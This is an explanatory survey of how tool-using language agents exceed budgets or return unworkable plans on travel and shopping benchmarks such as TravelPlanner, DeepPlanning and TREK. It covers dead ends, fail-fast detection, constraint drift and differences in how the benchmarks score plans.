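# Budget and feasibility failures in tool-using language agents, and the effect of detecting them early

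## Tool-using agents and the limits their plans must respect

A language agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools such as a flight search or a product database and reading the results until it gives a final answer. Developers use such agents to plan trips, fill shopping baskets and order stock for warehouses. These tasks have limits, usually a budget, and agents often return plans that exceed the limit or can't be carried out, for instance because a flight in the plan does not exist. Several remedies depend on detecting the failure before the agent finishes the plan. Early detection could save the computation that a hopeless attempt would have used. It could also leave money and options open for a different choice, so that more attempts end in a valid plan. These benefits are separate, so a method that saves computation does not necessarily produce better plans.

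### The agent loop

The model only produces text. Ordinary software around it, called a harness, does the rest. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The harness combines the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools into one text, the prompt, and sends it to the model. If the model replies with a request for a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model replies without a tool call, and that reply is the final answer. *How the agent loop works* describes the same cycle for Anthropic's agent software. A run is one attempt at a task, from the request to the final answer or to the point at which something stops the agent.

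The prompt grows with every tool call because the agent adds the result to it. Bolin notes that an agent may make hundreds of calls before it answers, which can exhaust the context window, the maximum number of tokens (word fragments) that one query can hold. Codex avoids this by replacing a long history with a shorter one. In a travel-planning run, the spending limit appears near the top of the prompt, and the prices appear one at a time further down.

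The agent has to get prices from tool calls because it cannot know them beforehand. Suppose a user wants a three-day trip for at most $1,000. The model requests a flight search for a given date and gets a fare, then requests a hotel search and gets nightly rates. The prompt contains the numbers needed to compute a total only after several such calls. *TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of travel requests, sets each air fare by multiplying the distance by a random factor between 0.2 and 0.5, so a model cannot work out the price from general knowledge about air travel. The agent also needs tool calls to learn what is available. *DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of travel and shopping tasks, includes obstacles that are absent from the request and can be found only through a tool call, such as an attraction that closes on the planned day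 or a flight with few seats left.

### Hard constraints, preferences and budgets

A hard constraint is a condition that a plan must meet to be valid, while a preference only ranks valid plans. *HiMAP-Travel* (Bui, Li and Liu, 2026), which presents a travel-planning system with several cooperating agents, defines a hard-constraint function that maps a plan to 0 or 1 and a preference function that maps it to a real number. A plan that breaks the spending limit is therefore invalid, however good its hotel is. The agent should maximise the expected preference score while keeping the probability of a valid plan at or above 1 − δ, where δ is a small tolerance.

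Benchmarks sometimes report hard constraints as a fraction, which can hide the fact that a plan has failed. *Trip+* (2026) defines hard constraints as user requirements that a response must satisfy to answer the task at all, but scores each plan by the fraction of evaluated hard checks it passes. A plan that passes four out of five checks therefore scores 0.8, even though the user cannot accept it.

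Constraints also differ in how much of the plan they cover. A local constraint concerns one step: the hotel must accept pets, the flight must leave after 7 a.m. The agent can usually settle it by reading one record. A global constraint concerns the plan as a whole, and no single record settles it. Total cost is the standard case, along with total time. For a plan whose n steps cost c₁, c₂, …, cₙ, and a limit B, the budget constraint is

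c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ ≤ B.

Each cost has to include its multipliers (two nights, four travellers). Every item can look reasonable next to B while the sum exceeds it.

The formula is harder to apply to shopping, because the cost of one item can depend on the others. Zhang and colleagues include coupon rules under which a basket with higher list prices becomes the cheapest after discounts. Here c₁ must be the discounted price, which the agent cannot calculate until it has chosen the rest of the basket. One of their sample requirements is that total spending exceed 4,500 yuan, rather than stay under a limit.

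Besides the money its plan commits, an agent uses up resources of its own while it works: tokens, running time and fees for paid tool calls. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether agents can estimate what a task will cost, calls the agent's own computation the internal budget and the costs of its actions in the world the external budget. The internal budget is mainly a token count, summed over all turns, with one cap. The external budget can have several dimensions, each with its own total and cap. In the study's warehouse simulation, the agent manages stock over 24 weeks under limits on dollars, weeks and storage space. These dimensions affect each other, since more stock can bring in more revenue but fills the warehouse.

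The two kinds of budget are easy to confuse when both are in dollars. Anthropic offers developers a setting that stops a run once the cost of running the agent reaches a chosen amount; the default is no limit. This setting does not limit what the agent's plan would cost a traveller. A run could use fifty cents of computation and return a trip $120 over the traveller's budget, or it could reach its computation cap while still planning a trip the traveller could afford.

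### One trip, three failures

In the three-day trip example, the traveller has a limit of $1,000. The outbound flight costs $300 and the return flight $260. Meals cost $40 a day. The traveller needs two hotel nights, and the search finds one hotel at $120 a night and another at $220.

| Day | What it includes | With the $120 hotel | With the $220 hotel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Outbound flight, hotel night, meals | $460 | $560 |
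| 2 | Hotel night, meals | $160 | $260 |
| 3 | Meals, return flight | $300 | $300 |
| Total | | $920 | $1,120 |

An agent that books the expensive hotel exceeds the budget, with a total of $1,120. A valid plan was available that differed only in the choice of hotel. Even one night at the expensive hotel and the other at the cheap one would bring the total to $1,020, which is still over the limit.

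The $1,120 trip is 12% over budget, so it fails the budget as a hard constraint. *TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), another travel benchmark, also grades the size of the excess for diagnosis. The score falls exponentially as the overspend grows, from 0.37 for a plan 25% over budget to 0.14 for one 50% over. The $1,120 trip would score about 0.62, but it would get no credit on the benchmark's headline measure, which counts only plans with a perfect score on every applicable dimension.

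If the limit drops to $900 and prices stay the same, the cheapest combination still costs $920. The request is now an infeasible task, meaning that no plan can satisfy it, and the agent should refuse and explain why. Qi and colleagues made 267 of their 800 tasks infeasible, split equally among three causes: the request names a hotel, attraction or car type that does not exist at the destination, it requires a direct flight that nobody operates, or it sets a budget below the lowest possible cost. An agent gets credit on these tasks only if it refuses and names the right cause.

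To justify rejecting a task as over budget, an agent needs to know the least the task could cost, not just the cost of one plan, and whether it knows this depends on how thoroughly it has searched. An agent that had found only the $220 hotel would calculate a total of $1,120 and might wrongly declare the original $1,000 trip impossible.

The last failure comes from dividing the money in advance. If $1,000 is split evenly over three days, each day gets about $333. Day one needs at least $460 because it includes the outbound flight, so no plan for day one can fit its share. Days two and three leave more than $200 of their shares unused. In an infeasible allocation like this one, at least one step cannot fit its share, although the whole task can fit the budget. Shares of $500, $180 and $320 would have worked.

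Systems that plan each day separately can have this problem. In HiMAP-Travel, a coordinating agent gives each day a budget hint, and the hints may not add up to more than the total budget. The even split obeys that rule but still fails on day one, so Bui and colleagues let the agent planning a day reject its assignment with a short structured message containing a status, an estimated shortfall and the type of problem. In the example, the day-one agent would report a budget shortfall of about $127, and the coordinator could then revise the plan. The hints are only guidance, and separate software enforces the overall limit.

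The three cases need different fixes, though they can look alike because in each a sum exceeds a limit. The $1,120 plan needs a cheaper hotel, the $900 request needs an honest refusal or a larger budget, and the even split needs a different division of the same money. An agent can also reach a dead end, where its partial plan is still within the limit but every way of completing it would exceed the limit.

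### TravelPlanner

Much of the evidence on these failures comes from TravelPlanner. Xie and colleagues assembled 1,225 travel requests in English: 45 for training, 180 for validation and 1,000 for testing. Trips last three, five or seven days and cover one, two or three cities. Easy requests are for a single traveller, and the main constraint is the budget. Medium requests are for two to eight people and add a requirement about cuisine, room type or room rules. Hard requests have three requirements, chosen from these categories and transport, such as a refusal to fly.

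The agent has six search tools, for cities, flights, driving distances, restaurants, attractions and accommodation, which draw on a fixed database of nearly four million records, almost all of them flights. A seventh tool writes findings into a notebook, and the planning step receives only what the notebook contains. The agent produces an itinerary but buys nothing, so the cost in question is what someone would pay to book that itinerary. Xie and colleagues also run a reduced version, called sole-planning, in which the model is given the necessary information at the outset and only has to plan. Comparing the two versions helps separate search failures from planning failures.

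Automatic scripts check each itinerary against thirteen conditions. Eight are what Xie and colleagues call commonsense constraints:

- everything in the plan exists in the database;
- no key information is missing, such as a place to sleep;
- each day's activities lie in that day's city;
- the route between cities is reasonable;
- restaurants do not repeat;
- attractions do not repeat;
- means of transport do not conflict, as driving one's own car and flying would;
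- each stay meets the accommodation's minimum number of nights.

The other five are budget, room rule, room type, cuisine and transport. Xie and colleagues call only these five "hard constraints", because they come from the user. In the general sense of the term, all thirteen are hard, since a plan fails if it breaks any that applies. Xie and colleagues also single out budget and minimum nights as global constraints, which require an agent to anticipate later steps when it makes the current choice.

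The benchmark has several measures, which can give widely different results. The delivery rate is the share of requests for which the agent produces a final plan within 30 steps. The micro pass rate is the fraction of all constraints, pooled across all plans, that are met. The macro pass rate is the fraction of plans that meet every constraint in one group, commonsense or hard. The final pass rate is the share of requests for which the plan meets every constraint. If an agent answered an easy request with the $1,120 trip and got everything else right, the plan would count as delivered and pass all eight commonsense checks, but it would fail the final measure. The highest final pass rate in the original full test was 0.6%, achieved by an agent running on GPT-4-Turbo.

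TravelPlanner takes itineraries as free text, which GPT-4-Turbo converts into a structured form before the scripts run, so a conversion error could alter a score. Qi and colleagues criticize this weakness and have agents submit structured plans instead.

Every TravelPlanner request has at least one valid plan, because Xie and colleagues had 20 graduate students write a plan for each request and accepted only plans that met all the constraints in the evaluation script. They then reset each budget using the cost of the human plan, because their initial formula might have set budgets too generously. *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools* (2024) provides some outside support. It reports a system that searches for plans using a constraint solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of conditions. The system delivered plans for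 179 of the 180 validation requests and ran past its 30-minute limit on the other one. This is weaker evidence than the human plans, because a delivered plan need not pass TravelPlanner's own checks.

Budget failures on TravelPlanner are never due to an impossible request, because every request is guaranteed to have a feasible plan. The benchmark therefore cannot test whether an agent would recognise an impossible request. The infeasible tasks in TREK are a better test of that.

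### Fail-fast

For a language agent, fail-fast means stopping and reporting a violation as soon as a check can detect it, instead of completing the plan first. The idea comes from work on reliable computers. In *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, a report from the computer maker Tandem, Gray (1985) argued that each software module should either work correctly or detect the fault, report it and halt, so that the damage does not spread. In *Fail Fast*, Shore (2004) recommended the same approach for everyday programming. If a configuration file lacks a setting, a program that silently substitutes a default will run, but customers may later meet slowdowns that take days to trace. If the program instead halts at once and names the missing setting, the developer loses half a minute.

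Bui and colleagues apply the term to travel planning. In training, the agents that plan single days receive a reward for fail-fast detection. Bui and colleagues object that a system that checks only finished plans has to write out a whole seven-day itinerary before it detects a budget error on day one.

Gray's design also had a spare module take over the work after a halt. He conjectured that most software faults were transient, so the same operation would usually succeed on a second try. Retrying does not fix overspending, because with fixed prices the same purchases always add up to $1,120. An agent that stops there has no valid trip until it goes back and changes the hotel.

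## How often agents exceed budgets or return unworkable plans

The 0.6% final pass rate in TravelPlanner's original 2024 test amounts to about six valid plans per thousand requests. Failures can include not only plans that cost too much, but also affordable trips that repeat a restaurant and requests for which the agent never delivers a plan.

Overspending rates can be given as a share of all plans or only of failed plans. In TREK, published in July 2026, Qi and colleagues report budget failures separately, so both rates can be calculated. They gave 533 solvable requests to an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6. It broke at least one requirement on 53.8% of them and exceeded the budget on 5.3%. If the budget check applied to all 533 requests, about 28 plans were over budget, or about 10% of the roughly 287 that failed.

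Scores on TravelPlanner have risen since 2024, but often in systems that pair the language model with a solver. Qi and colleagues note that these systems score well above the original baseline. Because the solver makes the costs fit the budget, a high score is weak evidence that a language model would keep to a budget by itself. DeepPlanning and TREK are more informative about this because they give the model lookup tools but no solver.

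### DeepPlanning

Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba released DeepPlanning in January 2026. Its travel half has 120 tasks set in Chinese cities, each in a Chinese and an English version. The agent has nine tools for looking up things such as trains, hotels and restaurants, and each task's database averages about 7,700 records. The agent must return a minute-by-minute schedule with itemised costs and a budget summary. The shopping half has 120 tasks in English, with 15 tools and about 170 records per task. The agent must find products that match the request, choose coupons and return a cart.

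One of the sample itineraries shows how many separate costs go into a trip's total. Three people travel from Hefei to Nanjing for one night. They need two hotel rooms at 441 yuan each, which comes to 882 yuan. Six train tickets at 67 yuan each come to 402 yuan. Seven local rides, charged per vehicle, not per person, add 211 yuan. With 1,338 yuan for meals and 90 yuan for admission, the trip costs 2,923 yuan. An agent that counted only one room would report a total 441 yuan too low.

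To score a travel plan, a second language model converts it into a fixed format, and code then runs 21 commonsense checks in eight groups. One group checks whether the costs are calculated correctly. A plan earns an eighth of the commonsense score for each group in which it passes every check. It also gets a personalised score of 1 if it meets all the user's specific requirements and 0 otherwise. The composite score is the average of these two scores, and case accuracy counts only plans that are perfect on both.

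A plan can have a very high composite score and still be wrong. *HyperMCTS* (Xiao, Moudhgalya and colleagues, 2026) describes an itinerary that scored 93.8% but failed because it scheduled an attraction twice. That score is consistent with a single mistake, because failing one of the eight commonsense groups gives a commonsense score of 87.5%, and averaging this with a perfect personalised score gives 93.75%.

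For shopping, code compares the agent's cart with the correct cart. Zhang and colleagues adjusted each database so that exactly one optimal solution exists. A cart that fits the budget but misses a better combination of products and coupons therefore fails. The shopping failure rate is thus a poor estimate of how often agents overspend, and there is no separate figure for overspending in either half of the benchmark.

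The table gives selected results from the leaderboard that Zhang and colleagues updated in March 2026. Each result is an average over four runs.

| Model | Travel, composite score | Travel, fully correct | Shopping, fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.6-Opus (max) | 83.2% | 61.5% | 56.2% |
| GPT-5.2-high | 85.8% | 35.0% | 61.4% |
| Qwen-3.5-Plus (without thinking) | 81.6% | 26.3% | 48.9% |
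| Claude-4.5-Opus (with thinking) | 75.1% | 22.7% | 51.4% |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 62.4% | 5.9% | 61.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (with thinking) | 41.2% | 0.7% | 54.0% |

Success on one half of the benchmark poorly predicts success on the other. Gemini-3-Flash-Preview had the best shopping result on the leaderboard but produced a correct travel plan only about once in 17 attempts.

The shopping results also changed a lot with the benchmark's March update, in which Zhang and colleagues revised several shopping tasks and corrected errors in the answer key. GPT-5.2-high rose from 54.2% to 61.4% and DeepSeek-V3.2 without thinking from 10.6% to 38.0%, while their travel results stayed the same. Small differences between models on the shopping tasks are probably weak evidence that one model is better.

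To see why plans fail, Zhang and colleagues annotated 140 failed runs by Claude-4.5-Opus, 80 from travel and 60 from shopping. The largest category was failure to fit decisions together into a whole plan, with 101 cases in travel and 52 in shopping. It includes overlapping activities, repetitive restaurant choices, and missed combinations of products and coupons. One run can contain several errors, so these counts don't show what share of failed runs had this problem.

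In 86 travel cases and 21 shopping cases, the agent overlooked a constraint that the request did not mention, for instance by trying to book four people on a flight with two seats left. Agents also skipped necessary tool calls. They often failed to look up the travel time between two places, and this happened more as the number of attractions grew. Some errors changed the costs directly, as when the agent retrieved a price of 100 yuan but wrote 150 in the plan, which makes the total wrong even if the agent adds correctly. Zhang and colleagues conclude that agents still lack reliable ways to check a whole plan and to go back and change earlier decisions.

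Agents that made more tool calls generally produced better travel plans. GPT-5.2-high made about 224 calls per task. Thinking before acting also raised Claude-4.5-Opus's share of fully correct travel plans from 6.7% to 22.7%, even though its tool calls fell from 79.5 to 72.9 per task.

### Later results on DeepPlanning

In September 2026, Xiao and colleagues tested smaller and cheaper models on DeepPlanning. Qwen3.6-27B, running in an ordinary agent loop, had a composite travel score of 74.2% but got only 10.4% of its travel plans fully right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 13.4% fully right.

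With an added search procedure, the agent makes many complete attempts at the same task, and a checker scores each from 0 to 1. Software uses these scores to decide which choices to try next, then returns the highest-scoring attempt. The method's new element is pooling scores across attempts. If two attempts choose the same flight and hotel in a different order, both scores count as evidence about that combination. With this procedure, Qwen3.6-27B produced fully correct travel plans 33.8% of the time, close to GPT-5.2-high's 35.0%.

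Reflexion, an older and simpler method in which the agent revises its attempts using feedback, achieved about half of this gain, reaching 21.7%. Both results depend on feedback about finished attempts, and the search also requires a replayable environment. Xiao and colleagues target settings of this kind. An agent cannot retry the purchase of a non-refundable ticket, so the method would have to run before the agent spends any money.

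### Budget failures in TREK

TREK shows how much models differ in keeping to a budget. Qi and colleagues ran 15 models in the same agent software, with 15 searches per task and instructions that describe the evaluator's rules. The table shows six of the models. The three middle columns give the share of applicable tasks on which the agent failed a requirement.

| Model | Over budget | Too little travel time | Unstated needs not met | Fully correct |
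|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 5.3% | 13.3% | 53.7% | 46.2% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 8.3% | 50.7% | 73.1% | 17.1% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 30.2% | 64.2% | 79.7% | 5.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8.6% | 85.4% | 77.3% | 4.9% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 45.0% | 71.3% | 91.2% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 56.7% | 93.8% | 91.2% | 0.4% |

Staying within budget did not guarantee a workable plan. DeepSeek-V3.2 exceeded the budget on only 8.6% of tasks, but on 85.4% it scheduled events too close together, for example by leaving less time between two attractions than the journey takes. It produced fewer correct plans than Mistral-Large-3, which exceeded the budget more than three times as often.

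GPT-5.6 most often failed to meet needs that the request only implied. For example, if a request says that the user is travelling with pets, the hotel has to offer suitable facilities. Qi and colleagues set a fixed list of required facilities for each of 13 types of traveller. The agents knew that they had to meet these needs but had to work out what they were. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that surveys support the general concerns but not the particular lists. Some of these failures may therefore reflect reasonable disagreement about what a traveller needs, and the 46.2% would probably be higher under a more generous list. The budget figures do not have this problem, since they depend only on prices and a stated limit.

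The budget was tight for 267 of the solvable tasks, at 2% to 10% above the cost of the cheapest valid plan, and looser for the other 266, at 35% to 80% above. The earlier $1,000 trip would be in the tight group, because its cheapest version costs $920. In the looser group, the same trip would have a budget of at least about $1,240, and the $1,120 plan with the expensive hotel would pass. An overspending rate therefore depends on how the benchmark sets its limits as well as on the agent.

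Including impossible tasks can also change an agent's overall success rate. GPT-5.6 correctly refused 97.0% of TREK's 267 infeasible tasks and succeeded on 46.2% of the feasible ones. Its success rate over all 800 tasks would be about 63%, but that is a poorer measure of its ability to plan. Qi and colleagues therefore report the two groups separately.

### Web pages, conversations and unsolvable requests

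In TREK and DeepPlanning, agents read prices from a clean database. *VeriTrip* (Xu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) instead gave agents a frozen collection of 8,210 web documents, some outdated or contradictory. Agents had to search these documents for flights and hotels, and could look up structured data only for restaurants. They also had to identify a place from a photograph.

GPT-4o returned a readable plan for 73% of VeriTrip's requests. Those plans met 84% of the individual hard constraints, but only 5.6% of the plans met every one. The plans also contained factual errors. Even Claude-4.5-Sonnet, which had the best factual accuracy, got only 68.6% of details such as flight numbers, departure times and hotel names right on complex requests. If a plan includes a flight that does not exist, its total is a poor estimate of what the trip will cost.

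*COMPASS* (Qin, Bai and colleagues, 2025) tests agents in conversation. GPT-5 plays a user who asks for help with a trip to a US national park and reveals the requirements over several turns. The acceptable rate is the share of tasks in which at least one of the agent's recommended trips meets all the hard constraints, such as budget, dates and room occupancy. *COMPASS* also tests whether the agent's best recommendation is among the top 10% of valid trips by the user's own criterion, often price.

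All the models usually returned acceptable trips, but they returned near-best trips about 20 percentage points less often. An agent can respect a $3,000 limit and still suggest a $2,900 trip to someone who asked for the cheapest one. Performance also fell when the agent had to combine flights with hotels, gradually for closed models and sharply for open ones. Qin and colleagues dropped tasks with very few valid solutions, so an acceptable trip is easier to find than the single correct cart in DeepPlanning.

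Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026) introduced TravelBench, which adds requests that an agent cannot fulfil, in *Beyond Itinerary Planning*. They found that even advanced models do well on some abilities and poorly on others. According to Qi and colleagues, the unsolvable requests lack necessary information, require a tool the agent does not have, or contain nothing to act on. They do not test budgets, so an agent could recognise all of them and still try to plan a $920 trip for $900.

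### One plan under different budget checks

Benchmarks define "over budget" differently. The $1,120 trip exceeds its $1,000 limit and would fail TravelPlanner's budget check. It would pass the check that Xu and colleagues describe for VeriTrip, which allows up to 1.5 times the stated limit, or $1,500 here. Their formula also counts only transport, hotels and tickets, while DeepPlanning's sample budget includes meals, which make up 46% of the total in the Nanjing example.

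Researchers do not agree that overspending is always a failure. *TravelEval* (2026) compares language models with two reference methods based on ordinary code. One must stay within the budget, while the other may exceed it moderately to include attractions the user would enjoy.

Pass rates also depend on how unreadable plans are counted. Xu and colleagues do not assess a plan further if their software cannot read it. GPT-4o's 84% pass rate on individual constraints must cover only readable plans, because it is higher than the share of requests that produced one. If every constraint on an unreadable plan counted as failed, the rate would be about 62%.

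### Why good scores on each constraint can produce few valid plans

A plan has to meet all its constraints at once, so small failure rates add up. TravelPlanner has 13 constraints. Suppose that all of them apply, that an agent meets each one 95% of the time, and that the failures are independent, so that breaking one constraint makes breaking another neither more nor less likely. The probability of a valid plan is then

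0.95¹³ ≈ 0.51.

Nearly half the plans fail, even though the agent meets 95% of the constraints. If it met only 80%, just 5.5% of plans would be valid. For 90% of plans to be valid, it would have to meet about 99.2% of the constraints.

Real constraints are not independent. If an agent invents a hotel, the plan can fail both the check that the hotel exists and the user's room requirements. A long trip with several cities makes many mistakes more likely at once. Failures then tend to occur in the same plans, so more of the other plans have no failures. Constraints can also conflict. If an agent switches to a cheaper hotel to meet the budget, it may lose the private room that the user asked for.

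If plans meet each of 13 constraints 95% of the time, the share that meet all 13 could be anywhere from 35% to 95%. It is 35% if no plan breaks more than one constraint, because the 13 failure rates of 5% then add up to 65%. It is 95% if the same 5% of plans break every constraint. The average pass rate per constraint is 95% in both cases, so the share of valid plans can't be calculated from it.

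DeepPlanning has an example of this with real models. GPT-5.2-high has a slightly higher commonsense score than Claude-4.6-Opus (88.5% against 86.1%) and a higher personalised score, but it produces far fewer fully correct travel plans (35.0% against 61.5%). The scores that Zhang and colleagues report imply that GPT-5.2-high fails an average of 0.9 of the eight commonsense groups per plan, and Claude-4.6-Opus 1.1. Claude's failures must be concentrated in fewer plans. Its plans with any commonsense failure fail at least 2.9 groups on average, compared with fewer than two for GPT-5.2-high.

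GPT-5.6's failures on TREK also tend to cluster in the same plans. If it failed each requirement independently, multiplying the pass rates would give roughly a third of plans fully correct, allowing for the tasks that name no type of traveller. Qi and colleagues found that 46.2% were fully correct.

### What stronger models have improved

The clearest gain is in travel planning, where the share of fully correct plans on DeepPlanning rose from 22.7% with Claude-4.5-Opus to 61.5% with Claude-4.6-Opus, although the newer model ran at its maximum setting. Shopping improved much less, from 51.4% to 56.2%. These figures from Zhang and colleagues date from March 2026, so they probably understate what the newest models can do.

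On TREK, GPT-5.6 exceeded the budget on about one trip in 19, even though half the budgets were tight. The second-best model, Kimi-K2.5, overspent only slightly more often but left too little travel time on half its tasks, compared with 13.3% for GPT-5.6. For the strongest models tested, going over budget is now one of the less common ways a travel plan fails. Weaker models still overspend often, and several of the 15 models tested did so on more than 30% of tasks.

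More computation did not reliably improve results. GPT-5.6 used about 46,000 tokens per task, while Amazon's Nova-2-Lite used 324,000 and got 2.6% of its plans right. Qi and colleagues could compare only one pair of models from the same developer to test whether reasoning helps. The reasoning model, Kimi-K2-Thinking, scored 6.6% and Kimi-K2.5 scored 17.1%, but the two are different versions, so the gap may have other causes. On DeepPlanning, reasoning improved Claude-4.5-Opus's results considerably, while Qwen-3.5-Plus did slightly better on travel tasks without it.

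## How overspending arises during a long plan

In the three-day trip with a $1,000 limit, an agent that picks the $220 hotel makes its only mistake on day one but doesn't exceed the limit until the last purchase. The delay can be longer in a longer plan. Agents also overspend because they misread prices, lose track of the limit or learn of it late, but the delayed effect of an early choice is the easiest cause to work out exactly.

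### Early choices that use up money for later steps

Suppose that an agent has finished the first k steps of a plan and has spent S = c₁ + … + cₖ. Let R be the remaining minimum cost, a lower bound on what the unfinished steps will cost. However the agent continues, the total will be at least S + R. If

S + R > B,

then no continuation stays within the limit B. When S itself is still at or below B, the partial plan is a dead end.

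The table follows the trip with the $220 hotel and treats the meals as one purchase.

| Latest purchase | Spent so far (S) | Remaining minimum cost (R) | S + R |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $920 | $920 |
| Outbound flight | $300 | $620 | $920 |
| Two nights at $220 | $740 | $380 | $1,120 |
| Three days of meals | $860 | $260 | $1,120 |
| Return flight | $1,120 | $0 | $1,120 |

After choosing the hotel, the agent has spent $740 of its $1,000 budget. The remaining $260 won't cover the meals and return flight, which will cost $380, so the plan can't succeed unless the agent changes the hotel. But the running total is still only $860 after the meals, and it doesn't exceed the budget until the agent adds the return flight.

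The margin is B − (S + R), which is $80 at the start of this trip. Buying the cheapest option at any step leaves the margin unchanged, because S rises by as much as R falls. A more expensive option reduces the margin by the difference in price. The $220-a-night hotel costs $200 more than the other one over two nights, so the margin falls from $80 to −$120. When the agent chooses, though, it sees a $440 hotel bill and $700 of unspent money, so the purchase looks affordable.

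This condition detects every dead end if the bound R is the true cost of the cheapest way to finish, but misses some if R is too low. An agent that has looked up the return fare but forgotten about meals would set R at $260 after booking the hotel. Its S + R would be exactly $1,000, so it would see no problem. An agent that chooses a hotel before searching for return flights knows even less about how much money it must keep in reserve.

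An agent can recover from a dead end if it can still change its earlier choices. While drafting an itinerary, it can change the hotel at no cost, as long as it realises that it should, but once it has paid for a non-refundable room, changing the hotel means losing that money.

Bui and colleagues recorded a run that follows the same pattern, using an early, single-agent version of their system. The request was for a five-day trip for four people to two Tennessee cities, for at most $5,500. After its searches, the agent priced the trip one day at a time. Day one came to $2,538.60 and day two to $2,500, which left $461.40 for the other three days. The finished plan cost $9,358.90, or 70% over budget. After day two, the plan very probably could not have been completed within budget, but this isn't certain because the record doesn't include the cheapest prices for the remaining days. The cost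 tool reported a total for each day, which would have looked modest next to $5,500.

Theory gives a reason to expect this from agents that plan only a few steps ahead. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) examines agents that pick the best-looking option at each step and agents that also consider the next k steps. It proves that, in the worst case, the gap between the best possible result and the result of looking k steps ahead grows in proportion to H/(k + 1), where H is the total number of steps. For a 20-step plan, this ratio is 10 for an agent that looks one step ahead and 4 for one that looks four steps ahead.

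The worst case occurs when the decisive consequence comes just after the last step the agent considers. Travel plans can come close to this, because the return flight is expensive and comes last. The agent can allow for the flight without simulating the whole trip by adding up the cheapest known prices of everything still missing from the plan, which gives it a value for R.

### Planning days without an overall allocation

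To test what happens when no money is reserved for later, Bui and colleagues removed HiMAP-Travel's coordinator, which normally chooses the cities and gives daily budget hints. The day planners then worked in parallel, each seeing the same total budget. The share of plans over budget rose from 4.1% to 28.4%, and the final pass rate fell from 52.8% to 38.5%.

Without the coordinator, 18.7% of plans exceeded the budget by more than 10%, and 24.9% left more than $500 unspent. On average, these plans used 67% of the budget, compared with 94% for the full system. Underspending keeps a plan within budget, but the plan may leave out a room or meal that the user asked for and could have afforded.

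Some of the overspending came from choosing an expensive city, which raises the remaining minimum cost before the agent has spent anything. For trips with a budget under $600 a day, the system without a coordinator chose New York, San Francisco or Los Angeles 41.2% of the time, compared with 8.3% for the full system.

Overspending also caused failures that a budget check would miss. In 23.4% of cases without the coordinator, an early mistake made later days fail too, compared with 2.1% for the full system. In the typical case Bui and colleagues describe, day one uses 55% of the budget, and the planner for day two skips essential bookings to save money. The resulting plan may be within budget, but it fails because it is incomplete. A benchmark's overspending rate can therefore understate how often overspending ruins a plan.

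The exact figures need some caution. It is hard to explain why 28.4% of plans went over budget without the coordinator, because the planners still shared a ledger, a spending record outside the model, which should have rejected any purchase that broke the overall limit.

### The spending limit in a growing prompt

In a March 2026 paper accepted at the machine-learning conference ICML, Bui and colleagues argue that agents attend less to the budget limit as search results accumulate in the prompt, an effect they call constraint drift. Their main evidence is a day-by-day comparison of HiMAP-Travel and a sequential agent on five-day trips. The sequential agent plans the days in order in a single prompt.

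| Budget satisfaction | Day 1 | Day 3 | Day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential agent | 98% | 76% | 42% |
| HiMAP-Travel | 99% | 95% | 91% |

The decline is steep, but it doesn't establish the cause. Bui and colleagues propose that attention weakens but do not measure it. The comparison also doesn't vary the length of the prompt while keeping the trip the same.

Dead ends and accumulated costs would also produce a decline. If the figures measure whether total spending to date is within the limit, they cannot rise from one day to the next, because spending never goes down. The $1,120 trip would pass on day one at $560 and on day two at $820, then fail on day three, even though its only mistake was on day one, when the prompt was shortest.

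HiMAP-Travel's better results don't show whether long prompts cause overspending either. The system gives each day planner a separate, shorter prompt, but it also has the coordinator and the ledger, which could each keep spending down even if the prompt were long.

The 42% is also hard to reconcile with other figures in the paper. If it means that 58% of five-day plans ended over budget, those plans alone would be about a fifth of all plans, since roughly a third of TravelPlanner's requests are for five days. Yet the paper reports that the sequential agent's overall rate of budget violations was 12.5% in one analysis and between 2.8% and 7.1% in another, depending on the difficulty of the request. The daily figures may measure something else, such as whether each day kept to its share of the budget. If so, they are weaker evidence of whether the finished trips were affordable.

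DeepPlanning's results are similarly ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues compared three models on trips of two to seven days and found that composite scores fell as the trips got longer. The drop could come from the additional search results in the prompt, or from the harder planning problem, since a longer trip has more bookings to coordinate, more interacting constraints and more days over which a small mistake can spread.

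### Tests of constraint-following in long prompts

Experiments outside travel planning give better evidence that the effect exists in some models. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) reports 4,416 trials on 12 models. Each model had to investigate a fault in a web application. Early in the conversation, it read a file with eight rules about how to write its answers. Three were requirements, such as including an incident number, and five were prohibitions, such as never using bullet points. After 5 to 25 turns, the model had to write a long report, which software checked against all eight rules.

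Mistral Large 3 followed the ban on bullet points in 73% of reports at turn 5 but only 33% at turn 16, though it included the incident number every time. Three of the four models for which Gamage had detailed data over time followed prohibitions less well than requirements. The fourth, Gemma 4 31B, broke almost no rules in 363 trials, so long prompts don't always cause this decline.

A spending limit is a prohibition, since it tells the agent what not to exceed. But it requires the agent to keep a running total of its spending, unlike a ban on bullet points, which the agent can obey one line at a time. Gamage tested only formatting rules and notes that compliance with other kinds of rules might decay at different rates.

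Prompt length predicted failures, but the number of turns did not once the analysis controlled for length. Some trials added about 10,000 tokens of descriptions of cloud-computing tools to the prompt. For two models, Gamage also tried neutral descriptions of similar length and found that the content, rather than the length, accounted for 62% to 100% of the added failures. A travel-planning agent's prompt fills with flights and hotels relevant to its task, which are probably closer to the tool descriptions than to the neutral ones.

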